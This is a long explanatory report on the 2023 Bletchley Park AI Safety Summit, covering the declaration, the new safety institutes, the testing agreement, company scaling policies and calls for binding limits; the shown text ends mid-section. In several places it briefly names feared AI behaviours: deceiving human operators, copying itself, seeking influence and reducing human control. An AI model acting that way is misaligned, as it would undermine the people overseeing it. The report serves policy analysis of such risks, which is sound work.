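# How the AI safety community judged the Bletchley Park summit and declaration

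## The summit, its outcomes and the people who judged it

The AI Safety Summit was the first intergovernmental meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house near London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk.

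The summit drew close attention from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many of them had spent years asking governments to take that danger seriously. When a government did, they disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Some judged it by what a first meeting could plausibly deliver, and others by what they thought the danger required.

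### Why the summit took place in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a Time magazine report from Bletchley, Perrigo (2023) credited ChatGPT's popularity with reviving the once-niche idea that AI could pose an existential risk. The term covers human extinction and any other outcome in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

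In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many in the industry dismissed the idea as unenforceable. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI.

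Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June. His government wanted to appear both serious about the risks of AI and welcoming to business. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system, then told the public not to lose sleep over it. On the eve of the summit, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind that the biggest risk was missing out on the opportunities.

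The agenda focused on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The five objectives the government published in September covered a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research and a showcase of beneficial uses. They did not include binding limits, meaning legally enforceable restrictions on which AI systems may be trained or released. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the word "summit" had raised false hopes of an all-night negotiation over a legal text. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Bletchley was more of a conference and was never going to produce such a text.

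### Who attended and what happened

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) pointed out that 20 of the 40 industry bodies on the guest list had their headquarters in the United States. China sent a delegation, and Martin considered inviting China one of Sunak's boldest decisions.

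Donelan opened the first day, and King Charles sent a video address. The delegates then split into eight roundtables, following the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society such as election disruption and bias. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. In the session on loss of control, the safety community's main concern, participants judged existing models to be controllable and the future uncertain. The government published the chairs' notes the same day, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), with the caveat that they were not a statement of UK policy.

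Also on 1 November, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London announcing an American AI safety institute. Some observers thought she had upstaged her hosts.

On the second day Sunak convened a much smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her foreign counterparts. Sunak's group produced an agreement on testing new models, in which ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part. China did not. Sunak also interviewed Elon Musk on stage. The interview, which Martin called silly, accounted for much of the press coverage.

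Accounts differ on how many governments endorsed the declaration. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union, so writers who count the EU as a signatory give a total of 29. Perrigo's figure of 27 governments in attendance matches the UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which omits the host. That list also includes New Zealand, which joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, and leaves out Chile, which was among the original 28. A separate official statement about the expert report adds Mexico.

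### The outcomes and their legal status

Seven results came out of the summit or the week before it. None of them created an obligation that a court could enforce.

| Outcome | What it was | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (1 November) | Statement by 28 countries and the EU on the opportunities and risks of AI, especially frontier AI | No. It was a political statement without enforcement |
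| UK AI Safety Institute (launched at the summit) | Government body to test advanced models and research their risks | No. It had no power over companies or releases |
| US AI Safety Institute (announced 1 November) | Body within the Commerce Department to work on standards, testing and guidance | No. It was not a regulator |
| State of the Science report (2 November) | Expert summary of research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI | No. Its terms ruled out policy recommendations |
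| Testing agreement (2 November) | Plan for governments and companies to test new models before and after release | No. It recorded plans and ambitions and was not a contract |
| Company safety policies (27 October) | Documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | No. They were voluntary statements |
| Further summits (1 November) | A small virtual summit co-hosted by South Korea within six months, then one in person in France after a year | No. They were political promises |

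Ministers sometimes made the results sound firmer than they were. Paul Scully, the minister for technology, reported "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the text the participants issued, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and everyone present shares an "ambition" to put the results into practice.

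Unlike the summit, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed that week, on 30 October, placed legal duties on companies. It required developers to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. The order was not a product of the summit, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

**The institutes.** The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the government had set up earlier in 2023. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, conducting safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

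- capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in cybercrime or biology;
- effects on society;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

The same paper said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If the institute found something alarming in a model, it could warn the company and ministers but could not stop the release.

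The American institute started with a narrower brief. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The new institute was to help develop standards for safety and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test models.

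The new British, American and Singaporean bodies lack powers, which may look like a weak response to a catastrophic risk. The case for them rests on what policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little to regulate a technology well while it is new, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the bodies as a way to gather this knowledge quickly. On this view an institute is a step towards regulation, and its value depends on whether the later steps follow.

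The legal position in Britain has not changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that it still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access took 17 days to resume.

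The Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 the department's centre for AI safety was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), described concerns about the centre's independence.

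The State of the Science report was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, with a group of academics as writers and a panel of country representatives as advisers. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) states that the writers would summarise existing research rather than produce new findings, and would publish before the next summit. The report later took the name International AI Safety Report.

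### The people who judged it

The verdicts came from four kinds of people, whose jobs gave them different reasons to be pleased or disappointed.

Policy researchers study what governments could do about advanced AI and often advise them. They work at organisations including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, the University of Cambridge, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks. GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were on the guest list. Jess Whittlestone, the think tank's head of AI policy, attended as a delegate and told Time that the summit had left too little room for the dispute over open-source models.

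Among the advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March letter, was also on the guest list. Control AI, a campaign group in London, and PauseAI were not. PauseAI wanted a temporary halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, and its members stood outside the gates with placards on the first day.

Technical and forum writers were accountable mainly to their readers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, had worked since the 2000s on how to keep control of machines more intelligent than people, and by 2023 its leaders thought the industry's course would probably lead to human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, which also appears on LessWrong, a forum where the community does much of its arguing.

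Some of the people who judged the summit were insiders who had helped to run it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called publicly for a slower race towards "God-like AI", chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the institute. Matt Clifford, who ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First, was one of two representatives whom Sunak appointed to win over other governments and experts. The two had three months to do this, according to Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023).

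Hogarth and Clifford had the most obvious stake in the summit's success, since they were describing their own work. Bengio had one too once he had agreed to chair the report. Insiders and academics also overlapped. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and the institute before returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy, according to a progress report from the AI Safety Institute. Invited organisations may have wanted to be invited again. Campaigners had the opposite incentive, because a group demanding a pause gains little by praising a summit that did not produce one.

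Even so, a person's position and level of alarm don't reliably predict their verdict. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of the most outspoken people in the field about extinction, told Time that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". He praised the seniority of the guests and the near-unanimous agreement that countries had to work together. He also saw Bletchley as a place to lay groundwork, with policy to be made elsewhere.

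Critics such as the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the companies' influence and wanted more attention to present harms. Its director, Amba Kak, saw "complete industry capture" of the conversation. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* found similar complaints among trade unions and civil society groups. These critics thought the summit dwelt on speculative dangers, which is nearly the opposite of the safety community's complaint that it did too little about them.

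The evidence of what the safety community thought comes from public statements, blog posts and interviews. People who chose to speak tend to be more prominent and more opinionated, so these sources show which views existed and why, but not how many people held each one. The main discussions were also held in private, so those outside were judging from official documents and press reports. Leahy's comments to Time also predate one of the outcomes, since he spoke on 1 November, the day before the companies and governments announced their testing agreement.

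## The declaration: praise for naming catastrophic harm, complaints about what it left out

The AI safety community argued mainly about three parts of the Bletchley Declaration: a paragraph on frontier AI, a sentence about the companies that build it, and an agenda near the end. No one in the community disputed other parts, such as those on public services, human rights, and the needs of developing countries.

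### What the signatories agreed to

In the paragraph on frontier AI, governments acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". By signing this passage, they accepted a description of the danger but no duty to reduce it. The closest they came to calling for action was in the next sentence, where they called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and how to address them.

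They also traced substantial risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. The clause put the community's central technical worry into an intergovernmental document, though in rather dry language. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a blunter draft, dated 16 October, in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text contains nothing about a system seeking influence. The negotiators also softened "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities" and "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful", but strengthened "significant" harm to "serious" harm.

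The governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. The companies did not sign the declaration, and the governments agreed only to "encourage" them to be open about their plans. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took the word "encourage" as a sign that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought very likely to be insufficient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, he described the declaration as somewhat behind President Biden's executive order, which was binding.

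Under the declaration's agenda, governments would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would also write its own "risk-based policies" and collaborate with others "as appropriate". The same qualifier appears in their promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. A government could therefore sign, support some research and pass no law without breaking its word. Trager saw principles for cooperation but no roadmap, and the Center for AI Safety noted the lack of concrete policy goals.

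Mowshowitz thought the declaration set up two regimes, with countries going their own way on ordinary AI and promising closer cooperation on frontier AI. He wrote that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get so far. His reading fits the paragraph on international cooperation, but it fits the agenda less well, because there the signatories also allow for different national approaches to frontier risks.

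### Two stronger texts

In September the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2023), in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, had offered British ministers a ready-made declaration. Under his draft, governments would agree that advanced AI needed careful regulation, like other potentially dangerous technologies. Each would adopt a national strategy that included:

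- mandatory audits of potentially dangerous systems by independent third parties before release;
- monitoring of organisations with large concentrations of computing power;
- restrictions on open-source release above certain levels of capability;
- changes to liability law.

Under the draft, a working group would design a global agency to coordinate governance and ensure that countries followed safety standards. Brakel's roadmap for the period after the summit went further, proposing to license large training runs and ban the deployment of any system that failed its audit. Neither included the pause proposed in the March letter.

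The other text came from scientists from China, North America and Europe who had met in October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published it on 31 October, the day before the summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses "will" instead of "may".

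They recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines that, if crossed by a system, would require its operators to shut down every copy immediately. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Leading companies would spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. The scientists did not yet specify the red lines, but they identified some at a second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

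| | Future of Life Institute draft | Scientists' joint statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No mention; "potentially catastrophic consequences" | Existential risk in the coming decades | No mention; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Regulation | Mandatory audits and monitoring of computing power | Mandatory registration, audits and red lines | Each country's own "risk-based policies" |
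| Enforcement | Plan for a global agency to ensure adherence | Immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line | None |

The Future of Life Institute's draft and the declaration describe the danger in similar terms, as both use the word "catastrophic" and neither uses "extinction". They differ over what governments should do about it. A reader could therefore accept the declaration's account of the risk and still think its remedies far too weak. The scientists asked for more on both the risk and the remedies, but they did not need 28 governments to agree.

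### Why many people welcomed it

On the first day of the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on AI futures and responsibility at Cambridge, called the declaration "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He said it showed international consensus that frontier systems carried significant risks, with potential for catastrophe if developers neglected safety. He agreed with the sentence on developers' responsibility and welcomed the call for transparency. He was most heartened by the range of signatories, from Kenya to the United States to China, which suggested to him that there was more room for agreement than people often supposed.

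He qualified his praise with a warning that methods for evaluating general-purpose systems were immature, and that it was exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of a system that could take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. He said the real test would be cooperation on concrete measures, and he hoped the next summit would reach consensus on international standards and monitoring.

The post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* drew a similar response on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about existential risk. One contributor graded the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good. An Australian commenter was relieved that Australia had signed at all. Ed Husic, the industry minister who represented Australia at Bletchley, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic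 risk in a newspaper article in June. In August a senior government adviser had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Agreeing to the word "catastrophic" was therefore a noticeable change for the Australian government, even though it came with no duty to act.

Max Tegmark said that the summit had exceeded his expectations, although he had signed the scientists' statement and was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had demanded a pause. The institute's earlier requests to the British government help explain his reaction. It had asked Britain to invite China, collect companies' safety plans beforehand and arrange another meeting within six months, and all three happened. It had also wanted the summit to accept the need for urgent government intervention, "including hard law where appropriate", but the summit did little to meet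 that request.

**China's signature.** Before the summit, GovAI held a small expert workshop where most of those who spoke about China wanted it to attend. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, gives the reasons. China was a major AI power, so unsafe development there could threaten everyone, and export controls on chips would probably only delay it. Forums such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, excluded China by default. China would also be more likely to accept rules it had helped write, and its policy might soon become less flexible. However, one participant thought a Chinese delegation would make the meeting less productive, and there was a risk that others would speak less freely.

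A Chinese vice-minister attended, which the South China Morning Post described as a first for Western efforts to manage AI safely. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that critics who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything had been wrong. Martin argued that a set of principles would not deserve to be called global without Beijing's signature. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw the benefit as a common language for discussing shared interests.

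A common language is useful but a modest result, and China did not join the next day's agreement on testing. Mowshowitz was very glad that China came but thought a joint policy was still a long way off. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, found growing evidence that the Chinese leadership was aware of potentially catastrophic risks, and described a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western thinking. It attributed this to developments inside Britain and China, so the summit was only part of the cause.

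Sunak had complained a week earlier that only the companies were testing their models, and said governments should not let them mark their own homework. The new institutes addressed that complaint, at least in principle. The Center for AI Safety was pleased that Singapore had also set up a body for evaluations, because the country has strong ties to China and had already worked with Western countries on AI governance. Singapore's plans covered extreme risks, including deception and self-replication. One LessWrong commenter was struck that Britain intended to test models for deception when, in the commenter's view, nobody yet had direct evidence of a model deceiving its developers in the way researchers feared.

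Funding was a weaker point, since Congress had appropriated nothing for the American institute. Its parent agency had only about 20 people working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey feared that AI would have moved on by the time the institutes learned how to operate.

### Heim's check against six aims

Garfinkel and Heim had sorted the workshop's ideas into six kinds of valuable outcomes. Heim reviewed the list after the event and judged that the summit had made significant progress.

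| Aim set before the summit | An example they gave | What Heim counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statements by governments | A statement that extreme risks are a global priority | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Seeds of new international institutions | Bodies for research, shared standards or audits | The British and American institutes, as partners |
| Promotion of British AI policy | Plans for a licensing regime | "Remains to be seen" |
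| Commitments from AI companies | A temporary pause if tests gave certain results | Published safety policies covering nine areas |
| Greater awareness of the risks | Demonstrations and media coverage | The declaration and a British report on frontier AI |
| Further summits | Annual meetings and expert working groups | South Korea in six months, then France |

The aims in the left-hand column are so broad that a well-attended summit would easily have met most of them. The examples are more demanding, and the summit fell short of several. Britain announced no plans for licensing, and the two institutes were national bodies, although the expert report was to draw on many countries. Garfinkel and Heim had also hoped for shared promises from companies, but Heim counted the publication of separate policies. Even the declaration fell a little short of their baseline, since the signatories called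 for urgent study of frontier risks but did not describe them as a global priority.

Heim judged the summit by his own list of aims, but he left one open and said he hoped regulation would come next. Mowshowitz broadly shared his optimism but also criticized the weak points. He found the shortage of British policy noteworthy and pointed out that the American executive order had yet to become tangible policy. He considered cooperation between Britain and the United States the easiest kind of international cooperation to arrange.

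He thought Heim's strongest point was about awareness, but he was wary even of that, because people often talk about "raising awareness" when they are doing nothing else. He also worried that national security officials, whose support any serious policy would need, were interested only in misuse by foreign adversaries.

GovAI's later assessment was slightly less positive about the declaration. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung, Heim, Trager and colleagues called the first summit "largely a success", but said the declaration only briefly elaborated on its goals and contained little about how future summits would reach them.

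### The missing word

The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who gave the B+ pointed out that the declaration did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction. Control AI made the same complaint more angrily. People who take extinction seriously consider "catastrophic" a poor substitute, because humanity can recover from a catastrophe and learn from it. Mowshowitz accepted the word as adequate and thought the paragraph containing it was about as good as anyone could reasonably have expected.

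Mowshowitz was less forgiving of Sunak. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, Sunak (2023) had quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but he did not mention extinction in his closing speech on 2 November. Mowshowitz found this deeply disappointing, although he assumed that Sunak was trying to preserve the consensus. When a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep over the risk, Sunak replied that experts disagreed about it and that governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed that governments should act, but he did not see why disagreement among experts should reassure anyone.

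Sunak's tone changed less than this suggests. In October he had already called loss of control an extreme and very unlikely case and argued against rushing to regulate. In November he still spoke of "losing control of AI completely", which many in the AI safety community would call an existential risk.

Mowshowitz thought the summit was far better than no summit, and the promise of two more was enough for him to call it a success. He was also disappointed, because it fell short of what it might have been and he thought softer language on the most important issues had endangered its actual mission. He would not be surprised if people looked back in five years and saw either a watershed or nothing important.

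Defenders of the softer language usually say that it was needed to get everyone to sign. Martin's account of the first day supports this. He described a polite but fundamental disagreement between people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and a middle group, including himself, who saw a series of separate and manageable problems. Martin worried that exaggerating a remote threat would draw effort away from present ones, as he believed warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" had done in earlier decades. Aldo Faisal, a professor at Imperial College London, was glad that the declaration had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". A text that named extinction would have needed the approval of governments whose advisers shared these views.

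The defence is more convincing for the wording on control than for the absence of "extinction". The passage on control clearly became milder in the negotiations between the October draft and the final text, but there is no similar evidence that negotiators removed "extinction". The passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft contain "catastrophic" but not "extinction", so the British hosts may have settled for the weaker word before the final round of bargaining.

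## Voluntary company promises and the demand for binding limits

In the declaration, governments encouraged AI companies to be open about their plans but did not say what a good plan would contain. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Donelan had separately asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023. Seven published them on 27 October, five days before the summit. These policies led the AI safety community to argue over whether a company's promise could substitute for a law.

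### What Britain asked for

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), issued the same day, listed 42 practices in nine areas. The AI safety community had few objections to eight of the areas. In these, companies were to explain how they would test their models, share information with governments, protect the models from theft, accept reports of vulnerabilities, label AI-generated material, research the risks, monitor for misuse and check their training data. Many of the companies had already made promises in six of these areas in July.

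The government called the paper a "potential menu" and warned that some of its practices might prove unworkable. It did not require any particular combination of them, so a company could skip one without breaking a rule.

The ninth area was "responsible capability scaling". This was the government's name for what Anthropic and ARC Evals, a testing organisation since renamed METR, called a responsible scaling policy: a company's own rules on which safeguards it needs, and when it would stop, as its models grow more capable. In the government's version, it would work like this:

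1. Before training a model, and again before releasing it, the company assesses the harm it could do.
2. The company sets risk thresholds in advance, such as a level of help with cyberattacks that it would consider unacceptable. Each threshold should be specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has crossed it.
3. For each threshold, the company commits itself to particular safeguards.
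4. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company is prepared to pause its development or release.
5. The company informs the government, and outsiders check its work.

The government recommended setting thresholds with a safety margin, because a model might overshoot one before anyone noticed. It also conceded that the science of testing was too new for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably.

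On 27 October only Anthropic had a policy of this kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Most companies had not yet answered the only request that might lead a company to stop.

### The testing agreement

Ten companies made a further promise on 2 November by joining governments in the agreement on testing new models. Perrigo doubted how much it added. In June, Sunak had already announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. In November he did not explain how the new agreement differed, or say whether governments would receive a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or could only send it questions as customers do. Testers who hold the weights can examine a model much more thoroughly.

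The agreement included more companies and governments than the June promise. But the participants described a government's role mainly in terms of models developed in its own country, and most of the companies were American. The participants didn't promise anyone access to any particular model, so the terms of access were about as vague as they had been in June.

PauseAI considered testing before release a step in the right direction but wanted rules that applied before training. On its page for the Bletchley protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that a dangerous capability is very difficult to stop from spreading once a company has created it. The government partly agreed, acknowledging in its own paper that a high-risk model could do harm without being released, for example if someone stole it. That possibility is a good reason to act before training, regardless of one's view about extinction.

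### The dispute over responsible scaling

On 17 October Tegmark wrote that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who had coined "clean coal". Control AI made the fullest case against the idea in a paper written for the summit. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argued that responsible scaling put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show that it will be safe, whereas a company with a responsible scaling policy may keep building more powerful models until a test shows that one is dangerous.

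Miotti and Wasil had four other objections:

- The company polices itself, and may break its own policy if it believes that a competitor poses an unacceptable risk.
- Nobody knows which safeguards would control a system far more capable than people, as Anthropic admitted in its own policy.
- A company need not say what it will do once it finds a danger.
- The tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought to look for.

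The government's version addresses the third of these on paper, since it asks companies to choose their safeguards in advance and prepare to pause. The objection to the tests is harder to answer because of what the government had conceded about them.

These objections depend to different degrees on how bad and how close the danger is. The complaint about self-policing would hold even if extinction were impossible, because a company can break a promise about any risk. The argument about the burden of proof depends on the harm being severe. Regulators often wait for evidence when the damage is limited and reversible, but that approach fails if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself. The demand for immediate action depended on the danger being close. Miotti and Wasil cited experts who thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years, a period that ends in late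 2028.

In October 2023, Leahy told the Guardian that AI companies were trying to "capture" the summit, that responsible scaling amounted to having no policy, and that the world needed a moratorium. He was warning about the summit's agenda before there was an outcome to judge. At the end of the month, he signed an open letter calling for an AI treaty. On 1 November, he told Time that Britain had done a "really phenomenal" thing.

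Leahy's statements are compatible. In October he attacked a policy, and in November he praised a meeting where, as he said himself, policy does not get made. Someone who wants a moratorium can reasonably be pleased that governments, including China's, have started to talk. Tegmark likewise mocked responsible scaling and then praised the summit. Leahy's tone did change, though, because in October he treated the companies' influence as the threat, and in November he counted senior guests from industry among the summit's merits. He may have concluded that the attempt at capture had failed, but his remarks to Time do not establish this.

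He has continued to seek binding limits. By October 2025 he was campaigning with Control AI in Washington for a ban on superintelligence and warning that only 18 months might remain before a point of no return, according to a German interview, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025). He led Conjecture until 2026 and has since appeared on the Modern CTO Podcast as Control AI's US director, where he again suggested that a ban might be the safest course. These later statements are evidence of what he wants from governments, not of how he now rates Bletchley.

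### Soares's review and the three rankings

Just before the summit, Nate Soares, a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the government's requests and the companies' answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He considered most of the requests fine. He thought testing was at least harmless and might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary, reporting to governments was clearly good, and controls on training data were a minor matter. He was less happy with the request for research to "identify and address" emerging risks, because it assumed that companies could fix each problem and carry on. He thought the whole current approach to building AI probably could not be made safe at superhuman levels.

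None of the companies' policies came close to adequate in his view, and he would have given every one of them an F. He listed five things that governments should do as well, all of them more important than collecting policies:

- set limits on the computing power, and more generally the capabilities, that companies may develop;
- centralise and monitor the supply of AI chips;
- halt the development of better chips indefinitely;
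- set up independent risk assessments;
- prepare a plan for the moment when AI reaches the brink of serious danger.

Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries do the risk assessments, so that no one had to rely on a company's own estimate of the danger it was creating. In principle, the company might then pay a premium to the people it was putting at risk. The plan for the brink was meant for a case where the leading companies stop because they cannot proceed safely, while smaller groups are only a little way behind them. A responsible scaling policy doesn't address that case, because it binds only the company that wrote it.

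Soares's argument depends much more on how likely catastrophe is than on how soon it might come. He thought that AI so capable that human extinction would be practically certain if anyone could download it could arrive the following year or decades later. He wanted an indefinite pause in either case, because he saw only a faint hope of solving alignment in the coming decades. Readers who think alignment is a difficult but ordinary engineering problem will find his five measures far out of proportion, even if they expect superhuman AI very soon.

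Two other assessments appeared at about the same time. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely than Soares, added his own ranking to the review. A group of 15 led from Cambridge, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, scored the companies against the government's list. No one ranked Inflection, whose policy was a late addition.

| Company | Soares | Gray | Cambridge-led reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
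| Anthropic | 1st | Joint 1st | 1st (82%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd, close behind | Joint 1st | 4th (74%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, far behind | 3rd, far behind | Joint 2nd (75%) |
| Microsoft | 4th, close behind | 4th, far behind | Joint 2nd (75%) |
| Amazon | 5th, far behind | 5th, slightly behind | 5th (58%) |
| Meta | 6th, far behind | 6th, far behind | 6th (48%) |

The reviewers measured how well each company's policy fitted the government's list of practices, not whether a company that met the whole list would be safe. They gave two points for every practice the policy clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure, up to a maximum of 84. Soares and Gray were answering a different question, so Anthropic could score 82% with the reviewers and an F with Soares.

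It also explains most of the disagreement over OpenAI. The reviewers took points off because OpenAI had not yet published its scaling policy. Gray gave it credit for admitting that current methods of controlling AI would not work on systems much smarter than people, and Soares thought it at least professed many of the right priorities. OpenAI scored only about one point out of 84 below the two companies ranked just above it.

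Gray was sceptical about ranking documents. Unless a company said something foolish, he found little to compare, and he thought a serious assessment would have to look at the company's record. But the documents did differ in substance. Soares moved DeepMind above Microsoft because DeepMind wrote explicitly about a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes. The reviewers also found that no company met some practices, such as preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. Every company met the practice of doing safety research, so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely.

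Mowshowitz thought it was excellent that the companies had published their policies, because outsiders could now see how responsible each company was being and press for better policies or for laws that would make the good ones compulsory. After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that the world could not rely on voluntary self-regulation and that regulators needed the power to intervene at each stage of development, as they do with new medicines. He argued for this even though he considered GPT-4 itself "perhaps not overly concerning".

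Later events support part of this reply. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, including Meta and Amazon, the two with the lowest scores in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act. But the companies still choose most of their own thresholds. Publication made the policies easier to compare, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that the gap between careful and careless companies was widening because there was no common legal minimum.

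### The campaigns for a cap, a pause and a treaty

Control AI wanted governments to ban AI training that used more than a fixed amount of computing power. Miotti and Wasil proposed a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the calculations performed in training, which they took to be about the amount used to train ChatGPT. Only a single international laboratory would be allowed to exceed it. A company below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to prove that its system was safe. They also drafted a treaty and posted it on the first day of the summit (Miotti 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*).

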